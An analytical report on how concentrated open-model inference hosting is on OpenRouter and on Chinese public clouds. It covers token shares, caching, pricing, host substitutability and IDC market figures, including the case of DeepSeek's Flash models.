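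The free tiers' effect on the platform's total is harder to determine. Sinolytics, a consultancy that follows China, attributes a rise of about 150 percent in weekly tokens to Tencent's and Nvidia's free tiers. That figure can't describe the whole platform in mid-July, when the total rose 18 percent in a week to 62.2 trillion.

Xiaomi's growth in the spring is a second, less certain example. Its models had 13 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the four weeks to 14 April, up from zero a year earlier, by Codesota's count. Digital Applied, a marketing blog and therefore a weak source, writes that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro first appeared anonymously as Hunter Alpha. On the usual terms for such models, Hunter Alpha would have been free.

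According to OpenRouter's host list of 1 May, Xiaomi processed 11.5 trillion tokens over the preceding month, 12 percent of the platform's total. On the latest day in the list it processed 186 billion, less than 8 percent of that day's total. Alibaba's share fell further, from almost 10 percent over the month to under 3 percent on the day. Digital Applied reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus had launched as a free preview.

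Both declines would be expected when free access ends, but the link is indirect for Xiaomi. Its 11.5 trillion tokens appear under its own name, so they came after the anonymous test or outside it. Codesota values tokens from Xiaomi's model at about $1.50 per million, as if users had paid for them. Xiaomi's share could also have fallen because competitors released better models.

Xiaomi, the largest open-model host on 26 August, lost traffic again soon afterwards. Use of its main model, MiMo-V2.5, fell by nearly three quarters in the week to 6 September, from 9.14 to 2.35 trillion tokens. DoNews reported the drop without giving a reason.

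### Repeated input

Agents also inflate token counts because a model doesn't retain earlier requests. At every step, the agent's software resends the whole history, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results so far. If that history is already 100,000 tokens long, an agent that takes fifty more short steps sends more than five million input tokens, nearly all of them repeated.

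Hosts save work by storing, or caching, the results of processing the repeated part and reusing them at the next step. They charge much less for cached input, but OpenRouter's counts include every token sent, whether new or cached.

The effect is largest at DeepSeek. On 27 November its service processed 6.14 trillion tokens of one model, V4.1 Flash 1017, according to Vantage. Input made up 98.6 percent of them, and 98.6 percent of the input came from the cache. The new work is then easy to calculate:

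- New input: 6.14 trillion × 0.986 × 0.014 = 0.085 trillion
- Output: 6.14 trillion × 0.014 = 0.086 trillion
- Sum: 0.171 trillion, or 2.8 percent of the published count

At DeepInfra, which hosts the same model, the cache supplied 95.7 percent of the input. The same calculation from Vantage's figures gives about 0.128 trillion tokens of new input and output, out of 2.27 trillion in total. DeepSeek handled 2.7 times as many of this model's tokens as DeepInfra by the published count, but only 1.3 times as many new tokens. A small difference in the share of input that comes from the cache can therefore double a host's apparent lead.

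Cached tokens still take some computing, and an agent cut off from its host loses them too. The published counts are a fair measure of how much text agents move around, but they greatly overstate how much computing a replacement host would have to provide.

### Tokens compared with spending

Measuring share by spending gives less weight to free and cached tokens, but more to closed models because they cost more. According to Vantage's table, on 26 August the eight mainly closed hosts had 22 percent of the tokens and 68 percent of the estimated $17.0 million that users spent. Their tokens cost an average of $2.87 per million, compared with $0.53 at the 73 other hosts. Codesota found a similar gap between labs in the spring, when Anthropic had 12 percent of tokens and 46 percent of spending.

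Among the 73 open-model hosts, spending was slightly less concentrated than tokens.

| 73 open-model hosts, 26 August | Tokens | Estimated spending at listed prices |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest | Xiaomi, Tencent, Nvidia, DeepSeek | DeepSeek, SiliconFlow, Z.AI, Together |
| Top-four share | 43% | 37% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.068 | 0.061 |
| Effective number of hosts | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Hosts for 50% | 6 | 6 |

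Xiaomi has 15 percent of tokens but 5 percent of spending, and Nvidia has 9 percent of tokens but no spending. Only DeepSeek is among the top four on both measures, and it ranks that high on spending only because the table uses listed prices. At those prices its users spent $598,000 on 26 August, but Vantage puts the figure at $56,000 after allowing for discounts on cached input. Similarly, DeepSeek's estimated revenue for 27 November was $975,000 at listed prices and $84,000 after the discounts. The same correction would lower other hosts' figures by amounts that depend on how well their caches work, so the table's spending shares are rough.

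Neither measure counts users. One company with thousands of busy agents can account for more tokens and dollars than many small customers combined, and OpenRouter's host pages don't show how many accounts contribute to a total.

### Labs and third-party hosts

The five largest hosts in the August table are all labs, and together they carried 49 percent of the open-model tokens. Tencent is typical in hosting its own models. OpenRouter's *Tencent Cloud* (2026) lists six models there, all made by Tencent.

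Labs that serve mainly their own models carried about 59 percent of tokens across all 73 hosts. Another 9 percent went to Baidu, StreamLake, Relace and Morph, which have their own models but may also serve other labs' models. The remaining 33 percent went to 37 third-party hosts, led by Novita, GMICloud, DeepInfra and SiliconFlow. For these 37 hosts alone, the index is 0.103 and the effective number is just under 10.

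A large share gives a lab less power, or at least a different kind of power, than a similar share might give a third-party host. If Xiaomi closed its service to a user, other hosts could still run its published weights for that user. Those hosts might lack capacity if all the labs stopped serving at once. The 37 third-party hosts handled 3.4 trillion tokens that day and the labs handled 6.1 trillion, so the third-party hosts' load would almost triple if all the labs' users moved to them. Refusing a single user or agent would barely add to that load.

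Third-party hosts seem to have increased their share over the year. In the month to 1 May they had about 27 percent of tokens under the same rule. On 27 November two labs, DeepSeek and Tencent, still led with 29 percent of all tokens on the platform, followed by two third-party hosts, DeepInfra with 7.8 percent and Wafer with 5.3 percent. Most of DeepInfra's traffic was for a single DeepSeek model.

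Third-party hosts' positions are no more secure than the labs'. Wafer's traffic grew 65-fold, from 29 billion tokens on 26 August to 1.88 trillion on 27 November. InferenceNet had no recorded traffic in August and 687 billion tokens in November. Novita, the largest third-party host in August, fell from 571 billion tokens to about 148 billion, based on Vantage's breakdown of its models, while OpenRouter doubled in size.

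### From May to November

OpenRouter's list of 1 May also includes monthly totals, so the August calculation can go back one step further. For November, removing OpenAI, Google Vertex and Claude Platform on AWS from the published shares is straightforward. Stealth and the other five closed-model hosts were outside the top 15, and each had a share between 0 and 1.7 percent, so the results are ranges.

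| Open-model hosts | Month to 1 May | 26 August | 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-four share | 57% | 43% | 47–53% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.105 | 0.068 | 0.069–0.094 |
| Effective number of hosts | 9.5 | 14.8 | 10.7–14.5 |
| Hosts for 50% | 4 | 6 | 4 or 5 |

Hosting became less concentrated between spring and late August and then, most likely, somewhat more concentrated again as use of DeepSeek's newest model grew. From May to August, the number of hosts needed to cover 80 percent of the traffic rose from 8 to 14, and the number needed to cover 95 percent rose from 18 to 28. The comparison is loose because the first column covers a month and the others a day each, and because the August column leaves out whoever ran Ox Alpha.

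The top four companies changed far more than the index did. They were Xiaomi, Alibaba, MiniMax and Novita in the spring; Xiaomi, Tencent, Nvidia and DeepSeek in August; and DeepSeek, Tencent, DeepInfra and Wafer in November. By 27 November, the spring's top four together had at most 5.5 percent of the platform's tokens.

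## DeepSeek's Flash models: one open model on two dozen hosts

OpenRouter's platform-wide shares combine hundreds of models, but a user refused by one host needs another that serves the same model, or at least a very similar one. DeepSeek's Flash models are a good case because they have had heavy use and many hosts. In mid-June 2026, V4 Flash was OpenRouter's most used model, with 4.63 trillion tokens a week, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site. That was about a tenth of the platform's total. By 27 November, a successor, V4.1 Flash, made up 99.6 percent of the traffic at DeepSeek's own service, which was then the platform's largest host.

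The models are also fairly easy to host. DeepSeek released V4 Flash on 24 April under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to it. The download is 160 gigabytes, compared with 865 for the larger V4 Pro, and Willison (2026) hoped to run a slightly compressed copy on a laptop. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, up from 284 billion in V4 Flash. But it needs only about a quarter as much memory to cache earlier input, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, which helps hosts whose customers run agents that keep resending the same text.

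### Host counts for four versions

DeepSeek has published four main versions of Flash, and OpenRouter treats each as a separate model.

| Version | Released in 2026 | Hosts | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash (April release) | 24 April | 13, later 10 | 15, later 12 |
| V4 Flash 0731 (July revision) | 31 July | 20 | 26 |
| V4.1 Flash (September release) | 10 September | 25 | 34 |
| V4.1 Flash 1017 (October revision) | 17 October | at least 4 | at least 4 |

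An endpoint is one version of a host's service, with its own price and speed. DeepInfra, for example, runs three endpoints for the April release, judging by the prices Vantage records: a standard service, a priority tier at one and a half times the standard price, and a "flex" tier that costs 20 percent less than standard and that users must request.

Counting endpoints overstates how many companies serve a model. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports 26 endpoints for the July revision but only 20 hosts. If all 20 companies refused to serve a user, that user would lose access to the revision through OpenRouter.

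Hosts drop old versions as newer ones arrive. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423* first listed 13 hosts for the April release, and OpenRouter later listed 10. The host Doubleword retired the April release on 30 October and recommended the July revision instead, according to its *DeepSeek V4-Flash*.

At least four hosts serve the October revision, counting only those for which Vantage records traffic. The true number is probably much higher because switching takes little work. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with that open-source program, gives the same command for the September and October weights except for the model's name. The newer weights need no extra memory and score better on DeepSeek's own tests, so most of the 25 hosts of the September release had good reason to add them.

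### How the older versions' traffic divides

OpenRouter also publishes each endpoint's share of a model's tokens. The table below combines DeepInfra's endpoints. Other hosts also run more than one endpoint for the two newer versions, and the table counts each of those endpoints as a separate company. For those versions, the effective numbers and coverage counts are therefore upper limits, and the largest hosts' shares are lower limits.

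| Version | Hosts | Largest host's share | Effective number of hosts | Hosts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April release, earlier count | 13 | 45% | 4.0 | 5 |
| April release, later count | 10 | 33% | 4.2 | 4 |
| July revision | 20 | 18% | 8.7 | 7 |
| September release | 25 | 14% | 14.2 | 12 |

The April release had ten hosts in the later count, but four of them carried 93 percent of its tokens. The September release's tokens were split more evenly. Its largest host, DeepInfra, carried 14 percent, and the next three endpoints carried between 9 and 10.5 percent each. If the second and third largest belonged to one company, the effective number of hosts would fall from 14 to 11, which is still high for a single model.

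Even so, many endpoints handled very little of the traffic. Thirteen of the 34 endpoints for the September release each handled less than 1 percent of its tokens, and 3.3 percent together. For the July revision, 12 of the 26 endpoints together handled 2.4 percent. Users could still turn to these endpoints if the busier hosts refused their requests.

DeepSeek no longer competes for this traffic, so the even split is only among third-party hosts. On 17 October, DeepSeek replaced the September release with the October revision on its own service, while third-party hosts kept serving the older weights, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

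### The October revision on 27 November

The October revision has nearly the same technical design, but DeepSeek also serves it, and the revision's traffic is far more concentrated. For 27 November, the table lists Vantage's counts for DigitalOcean and Novita alongside those given earlier for DeepSeek and DeepInfra. New tokens are again output plus uncached input.

| Host | Tokens (billions) | Share of the four | Input from cache | New tokens (billions) | Share of new tokens |
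|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6,140 | 69.9% | 98.6% | 171 | 53% |
| DeepInfra | 2,270 | 25.9% | 95.7% | 128 | 40% |
| DigitalOcean | 248 | 2.8% | 95.8% | 14 | 4% |
| Novita | 121 | 1.4% | 93.0% | 10 | 3% |
| Sum | 8,779 | 100% | | 323 | 100% |

DeepSeek served at most 70 percent of the model's tokens. That figure assumes that no hosts beyond those counted served the model, in which case the effective number of hosts would have been 1.8.

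The rest of OpenRouter's data limits how much lower the share could be. The platform's 15 largest hosts that day included six others that might have served the model: Wafer, TypeSafe, InferenceNet, Cohere, Nebius and Baidu. Together they processed 5.27 trillion tokens across all models, according to Vantage. One could also assume that the remaining hosts were as large relative to DigitalOcean as they were for the September release, of which DigitalOcean had 4.8 percent.

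| Assumption about the other hosts | Model's total (trillions) | DeepSeek's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them served it | 8.8 | 70% | 1.8 |
| Same size relative to DigitalOcean as for the September release | 12.9 | 48% | 3.7 |
| The six large hosts served nothing else | 14.0 | 44% | 4.0 |

The last row leaves out smaller hosts, so it isn't a strict limit. But for DeepSeek's share to fall below a third, the model would have had to process more than 18.4 trillion tokens, half of everything OpenRouter handled that day. A share between 44 and 70 percent is much more likely, with an effective number between about two and four. The September release, which any of these hosts could run with the same command, had an effective number of up to 14.

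The September release, whose traffic was more evenly divided among hosts, probably handled no more than a quarter as many tokens as the more concentrated October revision. Comparing the September release's token shares with Vantage's counts for 27 November gives a total of about 0.9 trillion tokens if based on DeepInfra and 2.2 trillion if based on DigitalOcean.

DeepSeek's lead reverses the trend of 2025. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* found that use of R1 and V3 at third-party hosts had risen nearly 20-fold since R1's release, while the share of tokens that DeepSeek served itself had fallen every month. SemiAnalysis attributed the shift to the service quality DeepSeek chose to offer at its low prices. A lab can evidently lose its lead as host of its own model within months.

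Growth since October has been uneven across third-party hosts. Between 17 October and 27 November, DeepInfra's total traffic rose from 0.60 to 2.70 trillion tokens a day, while DigitalOcean's fell slightly and Novita's nearly halved. DigitalOcean had grown rapidly before that, from 45 billion tokens on 5 October to 720 billion a week later. Hosts with little traffic may therefore have more spare capacity, or be able to add it sooner, than their shares suggest.

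### OpenRouter's routing rule and the pull of the cache

OpenRouter picks the host for most requests, unless the user has limited the choice. By default, it routes a Flash request roughly as follows.

1. The router takes the user's mode. "Balanced" weighs price and speed, "Nitro" looks for the fastest host, and "Floor" looks for the cheapest.
2. It removes endpoints that the user's settings rule out. Flex endpoints drop out unless the user asks for them. So do "provisional" hosts, whose security OpenRouter has not finished reviewing, unless the user's privacy settings allow them.
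3. It lowers the priority of hosts that recently had a significant outage, as OpenRouter (2026) explained in a post about DeepSeek's models.
4. It makes the weighted random draw described earlier among the remaining hosts, and draws again if the chosen host fails.

The fourth step concentrates traffic on the best-placed hosts even when users have no preference between hosts. It also lets a new host with low prices gain traffic quickly without finding customers itself.

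Listed input prices for the September release ran from 5.1 to 45 cents per million tokens, so the highest was almost nine times the lowest. OpenRouter adds no mark-up, so the differences come from the hosts' own pricing.

The April release gives a rough idea of how a big discount can affect hosts' shares of tokens. In the earlier count, no host offered more than 41 percent off, and DeepInfra had 45 percent of the tokens. In the later count, two endpoints with 80 percent discounts together had 44 percent, and DeepInfra had dropped to 33 percent. Three hosts had left between the counts, so the discounts may not account for the whole change.

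For agents, the price of cached input matters more than the listed price. One endpoint for the September release charges 15 cents per million new input tokens and 0.3 cents per million cached ones. An agent that resends a history of 100,000 tokens at each step pays 0.03 cents a step after the first if it stays with the same host. If it moves to another host with the same prices, that host has no cache of the history, so the step costs 1.5 cents, or 50 times as much. Over 50 steps, staying costs about 3 cents and moving at every step costs 75 cents (ignoring new text and output).

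The cache therefore gives a host an advantage that lasts as long as the task. It can also favour busy hosts, because text that many users send, such as the standard instructions of a popular coding tool, is more likely to be in the cache of a host that receives it often. For the September release, 15 of the 34 endpoints drew at least 90 percent of their input from the cache, and they carried 72 percent of the tokens. Five endpoints that drew less than 70 percent from the cache carried under 2 percent of the tokens. Causation could run either way, because a host with few requests has little chance to reuse text.

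Caching makes it expensive to switch hosts repeatedly, but it barely hinders a user who has to switch once. In the example, an agent whose host refuses it would pay 1.5 cents to rebuild its history on another host.

### How strongly use responds to price

Demirer and colleagues used their host-level data from 2025 to estimate how many tokens a host gains when it lowers its price. Their most credible estimate compares daily changes across hosts of the same model. If one host cuts its price and a competitor does not, they measure the response as the change in the first host's tokens relative to the competitor's. This removes anything that affects all the hosts equally, such as a rise in the model's popularity.

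They found a price elasticity just above one. A host that cuts its price for a model by 10 percent can therefore expect to serve slightly over 10 percent more tokens, which leaves its revenue from the model almost unchanged. The data include many price changes, especially for open models, whose prices changed in 5.5 percent of weekly observations of a host and model, compared with 1.8 percent for closed models. Weighted by use, the figures were 10.5 and 0.9 percent.

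Demirer and colleagues call the estimate preliminary and say they can't fully separate cause from effect. For example, a host that is losing customers may cut its price to win them back, which would make price cuts look less effective than they are. Their method captures short-run responses, and it uses listed prices because OpenRouter had only recently begun to report cache prices. Some of the response presumably comes from OpenRouter's formula, which sends more requests to a cheaper host even if no user notices the price change.

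An elasticity near one is far too small to explain DeepSeek's lead in the October revision. After allowing for caching, a million tokens of the model cost about 1.3 cents at DeepSeek and 2.3 cents at DigitalOcean on 27 November. The cache rates and effective prices come from OpenRouter's own statistics, according to Vantage's *Methodology*. Since DigitalOcean's price was 1.8 times DeepSeek's, DeepSeek should have had about twice as many tokens, but it had 25 times as many. DeepInfra was about as cheap as DeepSeek but had only 37 percent as many tokens as DeepSeek.

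Something other than price must account for most of the gap. Some users may insist on the lab's own service because they trust it to run the model correctly, and a few very large customers could have settled there. Customers may also respond to price much more strongly over the long run than from day to day, as they gradually change their settings and the router keeps sending more traffic to the same hosts. Public token data can't separate these causes.

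### Why the hosts are unequal substitutes

All hosts of the September release start from the same weights, but their speeds on OpenRouter ranged from 38 to 260 tokens a second. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens in a step waits about 8 seconds at the fastest endpoint and 53 at the slowest. Over hundreds of steps, a task that takes an afternoon at one host could take more than a day at another.

Location requirements can further reduce the number of available hosts. OpenRouter lets business customers keep their requests within Europe, and a request fails if no European host can take it. Only one of the July revision's 20 hosts, Inceptron, is available under this option. The April and September releases had none.

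It is harder to observe whether hosts also differ in the quality of their answers. He and colleagues designed their study, cited earlier for its results on accuracy and changes over time, to find out. They tested older open models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Mistral, and recorded each host's accuracy, cost, delay and availability. Short tests covered maths, extracting facts, judging sentiment and predicting the output of code. Longer tests used 150 questions each from standard sets on school maths and general knowledge, and 100 programming problems.

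Hosts of the same model differed by up to 8.8 times in price and 68 times in delay. The differences in accuracy depended on the task.

| Model and short test | Hosts | Range of accuracy | Price ratio | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, classification | 7 | 100% at all | 2.3 | 68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, maths | 7 | 100% at all | 2.3 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, classification | 5 | 100% at all | 8.8 | 8 |
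| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 5 | 56–85% | 8.8 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B, maths | 4 | 53–72% | 1.9 | 3 |

On easy tasks, every host performed well enough, and the cheap ones were good value. Hosts differed more on tasks where the model itself performed poorly. Some of the spread in the short tests must be chance, since a few lucky answers can move a score by several points. Chance is a weaker explanation for the poor reasoning results of the Llama host mentioned earlier, because those came from longer tests.

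A host can unintentionally lower quality, for example by storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Hosts usually advertise their precision, but He and colleagues found that two endpoints with the same label could differ sharply in accuracy. Paying more didn't help either, except with speed. Higher prices went with shorter delays in all 21 combinations of model and long test, with a median correlation of −0.61, but the median correlation between price and availability was zero.

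The number of substitutes also depends on how quickly the user needs an answer. He and colleagues examined 12 combinations of model and task. All 12 had an adequate host if the user could wait ten seconds for an answer, but only six did with a limit of one second. The near-worst delay of the cheapest adequate host was a median of 7.8 times that of the fastest.

These results apply only loosely to Flash. In the study, the DeepSeek model's hosts scored nearly the same, but the short tests were too easy to show differences between them, and agents now attempt much harder work. A few of the 25 hosts of the September release would probably be too slow or unreliable for a demanding agent, though nothing in the study suggests that most would be.

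### A popular open model that depended on one host

Tencent's Hy3 is a rough contrast. Its free version led OpenRouter's rankings in mid-July 2026, but nearly all of that traffic seems to have run at one host, Novita. According to Vantage, Novita's daily volume rose from 0.49 trillion tokens on 6 July to 1.22 trillion on 7 July and 2.27 trillion on 17 July, when it made up 24 percent of the platform's volume. Novita's estimated revenue did not rise, which suggests that the extra tokens were free. Its volume halved on 21 July, the day Tencent's free offer ended, and was back to 0.56 trillion by 23 July.

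While the offer lasted, Novita alone could probably have stopped most use of Hy3, one of the platform's leading models. Users would have had to pay for Hy3 elsewhere or switch to another model, such as V4 Flash, which had many hosts that Novita didn't control.

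## China's public cloud: two companies with three quarters of the tokens

OpenRouter's hosts include many Chinese labs, but its data don't cover what businesses in China buy directly from cloud companies. The main figures on those purchases come from IDC, a market research firm. IDC counts the tokens businesses use when they call models on a public cloud, a service Chinese companies sell as "model as a service". Its figures show far more concentration than OpenRouter's.

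Volcano Engine is the largest host in IDC's count, and Alibaba Cloud is second. Volcano Engine is the cloud business of ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and the Doubao chatbot.

### IDC's count for 2025

Businesses used 536.7 trillion tokens on Chinese public clouds in the first half of 2025, according to IDC data reported by Yicai Global (2025). Volcano had 49 percent, Alibaba 27 percent and Baidu 17 percent. The full-year total was 1,944 trillion, up from 114 trillion in 2024, according to IDC's summary. Volcano's share for the year was 49.5 percent and Alibaba's 28 percent, according to 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*. IDC ranks Baidu third, SiliconFlow fourth and China Mobile's cloud fifth, but its summary doesn't include their shares.

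The 2025 total of 194 trillion tokens given in some articles is too low, because the first half alone came to 536.7 trillion. It also conflicts with IDC's daily figures. Use averaged 1.6 trillion tokens a day in January 2025, which would come to 584 trillion over a full year, and had risen to 9.6 trillion a day by the end of December. Someone probably dropped the last digit of 1,944.

Baidu's share has a similar problem. The machine-written digest beside Caixin's *ByteDance Pulls Ahead in China’s AI Cloud Race* (2025) lists it as 6.8 percent for the first half. But the shares of 49.2, 27 and 17 percent add up to 93.2 percent, which leaves exactly 6.8 percent for all the other hosts combined. The digest seems to have reported that remainder as Baidu's share.

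The annual shares of Volcano and Alibaba are enough to set a minimum for the Herfindahl index:

- Volcano: 0.495² = 0.245
- Alibaba: 0.28² = 0.078
- Sum: 0.323

The index is at this minimum if the other 22.5 percent is split among countless tiny hosts. If Baidu had all of it, the index would be 0.374. Either way, the effective number of hosts was about three.

| | Chinese public clouds, 2025 | OpenRouter's open-model hosts, 26 August 2026 |
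|---|---|---|
| Top-two share | 77.5% | 25.3% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.32–0.37 | 0.068 |
| Effective number of hosts | 2.7–3.1 | 14.8 |
| Hosts for 50% | 2 | 6 |
| Hosts for 80% | 3 | 14 |

Three hosts are enough to reach 80 percent in China. Baidu's tokens from the first half alone made up 4.7 percent of the annual total, which brings the top three to at least 82 percent. The two columns cover different periods, and the Chinese column includes closed models. Closed models don't explain the gap, though, because adding the mainly closed hosts to OpenRouter's August figures raises the effective number of hosts to 17.6.

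### Two first places in 2026

Businesses used 2,857.9 trillion tokens in the first half of 2026 and spent 10.63 billion yuan on them, according to IDC's next report (南山, 2026, *报告称中国MaaS市场暴增近9倍*). The token count was more than five times that of a year earlier, but only 7 percent of the 40,000 trillion that IDC had forecast for the year. IDC's headline shares now measure revenue instead of tokens, and on 29 October Volcano and Alibaba each announced that it had come first.

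| Share of revenue, first half of 2026 | All models | Language models only |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine | 45.1% | 10.2% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 25.2% | 46.6% |
| Zhipu | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Baidu | not given | 6.7% |
| iFlytek | not given | 3.5% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.27–0.28 | 0.24–0.25 |
| Effective number of hosts | 3.6–3.7 | 4.0–4.1 |

(The upper limits for the index assume that no unnamed company is larger than the smallest named one.)

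Video explains why both companies could claim first place. 钛媒体 estimates from IDC's market-share figures that about 89 percent of Volcano's revenue came from models other than language models, while about 87 percent of Alibaba's came from language models. Volcano charges 28 to 46 yuan per million tokens for its Seedance 2.0 video model. At those prices, video made up 3 or 4 percent of the market's tokens but nearly a third of its revenue. By June, Seedance alone was bringing in over a billion yuan a month, as 王 reported in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*.

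The language-model column is the better comparison for open-weight models, and it puts Volcano third by a wide margin. Volcano's share of language tokens is harder to infer from revenue, because it charges less per token than the industry average. If Volcano still had 49.5 percent of the tokens and Alibaba 28 percent, Volcano would have earned about an eighth as much per language token as Alibaba. But in 2025, Volcano's share of revenue was only a few points below its share of tokens. A large loss of token share therefore seems more likely than an eightfold price gap, although Volcano's 2025 revenue also included video.

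Alibaba's own figures agree with IDC's in direction but not in size. Its managers said that demand for tokens through its API grew more than tenfold from the end of 2025 to May and June 2026. Under IDC's definition, that would put Alibaba at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, but IDC's average for the whole market in the first half of 2026 was under 16 trillion. Alibaba must be counting something that IDC leaves out.

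IDC also seems to have changed how it measures revenue. 环球网's *IDC:大模型市场爆发,百度智能云在AI大模型解决方案市场份额占16.6%* put the market's revenue for the first half of 2025 at 1.29 billion yuan, but the growth rate IDC published in 2026 implies 1.07 billion for the same months. Small differences between the 2025 and 2026 shares may therefore not reflect real changes in the market.

Alibaba had claimed first place before, using a broader measure. In September 2025, during Alibaba's annual conference in Hangzhou, Volcano covered the city's airport and main railway station with advertisements for its share of model use. Alibaba replied that the proper measure was total revenue from AI cloud services, including rented graphics processors and software platforms as well as models, according to KrASIA's *Who leads China’s AI cloud race*. Omdia, another research firm, also ranks Alibaba first by revenue.

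The broader measure captures customers who rent machines from Alibaba and run open models on them. IDC's token count leaves these customers out, but Alibaba can still cut off their access by ending the lease. 钛媒体 estimates that model access made up only about an eighth of Alibaba's AI-related revenue in the first half of 2026, and computing accounted for much of the rest.

### Use outside the count

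IDC's count excludes the tokens ByteDance uses in its own products, such as the Doubao chatbot and Douyin, as Cheng explains in *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*. In 2025 ByteDance reported that its Doubao models were processing over 16.4 trillion tokens a day. IDC's figures give Volcano an average of about 1.5 trillion a day from business customers in the first half of that year, less than a tenth as much.

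National totals show a similar gap. China's National Data Administration put daily use at over 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, while ByteDance's own use had passed 100 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). IDC's daily average for that half-year was about a ninth of the national figure. Tencent's WorkBuddy assistant alone has since reached over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to 虎嗅网's *Token经济时代，中国云厂商开始分道扬镳* (2026).

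If IDC counted such products, ByteDance and Tencent would probably dominate the total. But users of these products don't choose a host. ByteDance decides where its Doubao chatbot runs, and someone banned from Doubao loses an app rather than access to an open model.

IDC also leaves out private deployments, in which a customer buys software and runs models on machines it controls. Government bodies and state-owned companies often prefer this for security reasons. According to IDC figures in 环球网, the market for such tailored AI projects was worth 3.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than twice the sales of model access on public clouds.

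IDC describes private deployment as less concentrated, and the little published data is consistent with this. SenseTime ranked second among suppliers of private model platforms with a share of only 11.3 percent, according to 罗 in *中国企业级MaaS市场进入高速增长期*. If the leader had about 17 percent, close to Baidu's share of the wider project market, the index could be no higher than 0.12. The suppliers have even less control over access than that figure suggests, because they don't handle the customer's requests once the software is running.

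According to KrASIA, Alibaba argued at its 2025 conference that counting only public-cloud calls misses much of the use of Qwen, its family of partly open models, because many customers run Qwen on their own servers. A September 2025 report by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan gives this some support. It ranked Qwen first by daily use in the first half of that year, with 17.7 percent, ahead of Doubao with 14.1 and DeepSeek with 10.3. These figures are shares by model, so they don't show who ran the models.

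### How much of the traffic is for open models

IDC also combines open and closed models, which is a more serious weakness for studying open ones. Volcano sells access to ByteDance's closed Doubao models alongside open models such as DeepSeek V3.1, and none of the published figures separate the two. People in the industry told KrASIA that Volcano's measure mainly covers closed models, which fits its heavy promotion of Doubao. Alibaba's model platform also earns most of its revenue from Alibaba's own models, only some of which are open.

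The result for open models depends almost entirely on how each cloud's tokens were split between open and closed models, which is missing from the data. Suppose all of Volcano's tokens in 2025 were for closed models, and all tokens on clouds other than Volcano and Alibaba were for open ones.

| Part of Alibaba's tokens that went to open models | Alibaba's share of all open-model tokens | Its contribution to the index |
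|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 0.31 |
| Half | 38% | 0.15 |
| A fifth | 20% | 0.04 |

In the top row, open-model hosting is about as concentrated as the whole market, but with Alibaba in Volcano's place. In the bottom row, it could be nearly as spread out as on OpenRouter. IDC's figures are therefore good evidence that two companies handle most of the model access that Chinese businesses buy on public clouds, but they don't reliably show how many companies those businesses could get an open model from.

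A few customers can also shift the market shares. IDC mentions an educational institution that used 200 billion tokens a day at its peak, or 2 percent of the market's daily use at the end of 2025. By April 2026, about 140 companies had each used at least a trillion tokens on Volcano, according to Cheng.

### AI Ping's 29 hosts

The study of AI Ping by Li and colleagues includes only open models, so it covers what IDC leaves unclear. Of AI Ping's 29 hosts in late 2025, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so a business refused by both Volcano and Alibaba would have had at least 21 other hosts to try.

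The study's index of 0.202 measures concentration among models, so it can't be compared with IDC's minimum of 0.32 for hosts. Li and colleagues have request records that identify the host, but they don't publish how traffic was divided among hosts. They withhold the raw counts to protect customers.

The paper's closest evidence on concentration is a comparison of slow responses. Some hosts handled over a million calls and responded slowly to fewer than 0.3 percent of them, while others had less traffic and responded slowly to nearly 5 percent. Traffic was therefore uneven, and some of the smaller hosts were worse substitutes, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to calculate a concentration index.

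The number of usable hosts also depended on the customer's software. Li and colleagues tested whether 18 hosts accepted two common formats for sending requests to a model. On average, 12.2 hosts per model accepted OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's. A business whose software used Anthropic's format would have had to rewrite part of it or add a translation layer to reach most of the other hosts.

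Automatic switching also worked less well than the list of hosts suggests. Some hosts returned an empty answer or an error message in a reply marked as successful. Software that retries only after a reported failure would not try another host, so the user would get no usable answer even though another host could have provided one.

The AI Ping sample doesn't represent China as a whole, just as OpenRouter's doesn't represent the world. AI Ping's sample includes only people who chose a routing service, and 77 percent of its default routing settings favoured performance. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. The list of hosts is more reliable than the rest of the evidence because it doesn't depend on which customers AI Ping attracts.

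### Why two companies lead

Cheng attributes Volcano's lead mainly to scale. Tan Dai, Volcano's president, gives the example of an engineering team that raises server utilization by one percentage point. For much the same engineering work, this frees the equivalent of 100 servers in a fleet of 10,000 and 10,000 servers in a fleet of a million.

Two techniques add to the advantage. A host can read the input and write the answer on different machines, each suited to its task. It can also cache earlier input, as DeepSeek's hosts do. Both techniques require complex scheduling systems, which may cost a small host more than they save. Volcano can also spread the engineering cost over traffic from ByteDance's own apps, which IDC excludes from its figures.

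Volcano's stable share is the main evidence for this account. In May 2024, Volcano cut the price of its Doubao models to 99.3 percent below the usual level, and rivals soon matched it. Nearly every Chinese cloud company then entered the market during 2025, yet Volcano's share rose slightly. By subtraction, it had 49.6 percent of the tokens in the second half of the year. Independent hosts have struggled to make money. SiliconFlow and other leading token sellers were moving towards stock market listings in 2026 before they were profitable, according to 钛媒体's *Token生意火了，但头部中间商还没赚到钱*.

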